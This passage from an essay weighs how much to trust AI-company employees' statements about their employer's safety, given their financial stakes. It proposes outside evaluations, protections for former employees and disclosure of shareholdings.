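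A large salary also doesn't show that Hubinger is insincere. Someone who believed in Anthropic's work and someone who cared only about the money would both stay, so we can infer little about his motives from his staying.

### When motive is a good reason for doubt

Rejecting a claim because of the speaker's motive is a mistake, since people with selfish motives often say true things. A man selling umbrellas wants your money when he tells you it is about to rain, but that doesn't affect the weather, and you can check the sky yourself. If a mechanic says your car needs a new gearbox and you can't check it, though, you have to decide how far to rely on his judgement, and it is sensible to remember that he would be paid to replace it.

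We can judge much of what Anthropic's defenders say without trusting them. Anyone can examine the argument that a careful firm should build AI because careless ones will, and Amodei's shares don't make it better or worse. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic "is trying its best" is harder to check, because outsiders can't see how hard the company tries, what it considered and rejected, or whose objections it ignored. We have to rely more on his word, so his employment there is a reason to trust the remark less.

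People who distrust a remark like that should believe what they would have believed without it. Suppose someone who knows only the public record thinks there is a 60% chance that Anthropic is doing its best. If Hubinger would have said so whether or not it was true, his saying it should leave that estimate at 60%. It shouldn't lower it to 30%, because an employee's praise isn't evidence against the company. He probably deserves a little more credit than that, because in the same reply he admitted something his employer might have preferred to keep quiet, though he could still be too generous to his friends.

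When Amodei answered Nathan Calvin's criticisms in October, he made the fair point, in Mowshowitz's summary, that people could suggest an ulterior motive for every costly decision Anthropic has made. If a company's restraint and its recklessness both count as proof of greed, accusing it of greed doesn't help anyone tell a good company from a bad one. A motive is still a reason to look for what a speaker has left out, because someone with a stake can mislead people without saying anything false. Amodei's list of sacrifices and Calvin's list of failings were both largely accurate, but a reader who saw only one would have got the wrong idea of the company.

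### Relying less on trust

Outside evaluators can replace some of this trust with evidence. Mowshowitz reported in October that METR had questioned the methods behind a risk report while agreeing that the risk was low. METR's agreement is stronger evidence than the same conclusion from a shareholder. Evaluators with an employee's access could find out whether managers had shortened a test to meet a deadline, the sort of thing Coxon expected but had not seen.

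Former employees also need to be free to speak. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a clause that would have stopped him from criticising the company, though Alexander writes that refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. Former employees' silence counts in the company's favour, and then only slightly, only if hundreds have left without complaint and without signing such a clause. Current staff need similar protection, especially after OpenAI's unexplained dismissals.

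Doctors who write for medical journals have to declare payments from drug companies. Researchers who vouch for their employer's safety could say roughly how much of its stock they own. An outside body could also survey staff anonymously to test Marks's impression that the most senior people are the most concerned, and to ask whether Anthropic is acting responsibly. Neither Marks nor Hubinger said whether it is when they replied to Coxon. Comparing the answers of people with large and small shareholdings would give some idea of how much the money affects their views, though the largest shareholders would often be those who had worked there longest and knew the company best.
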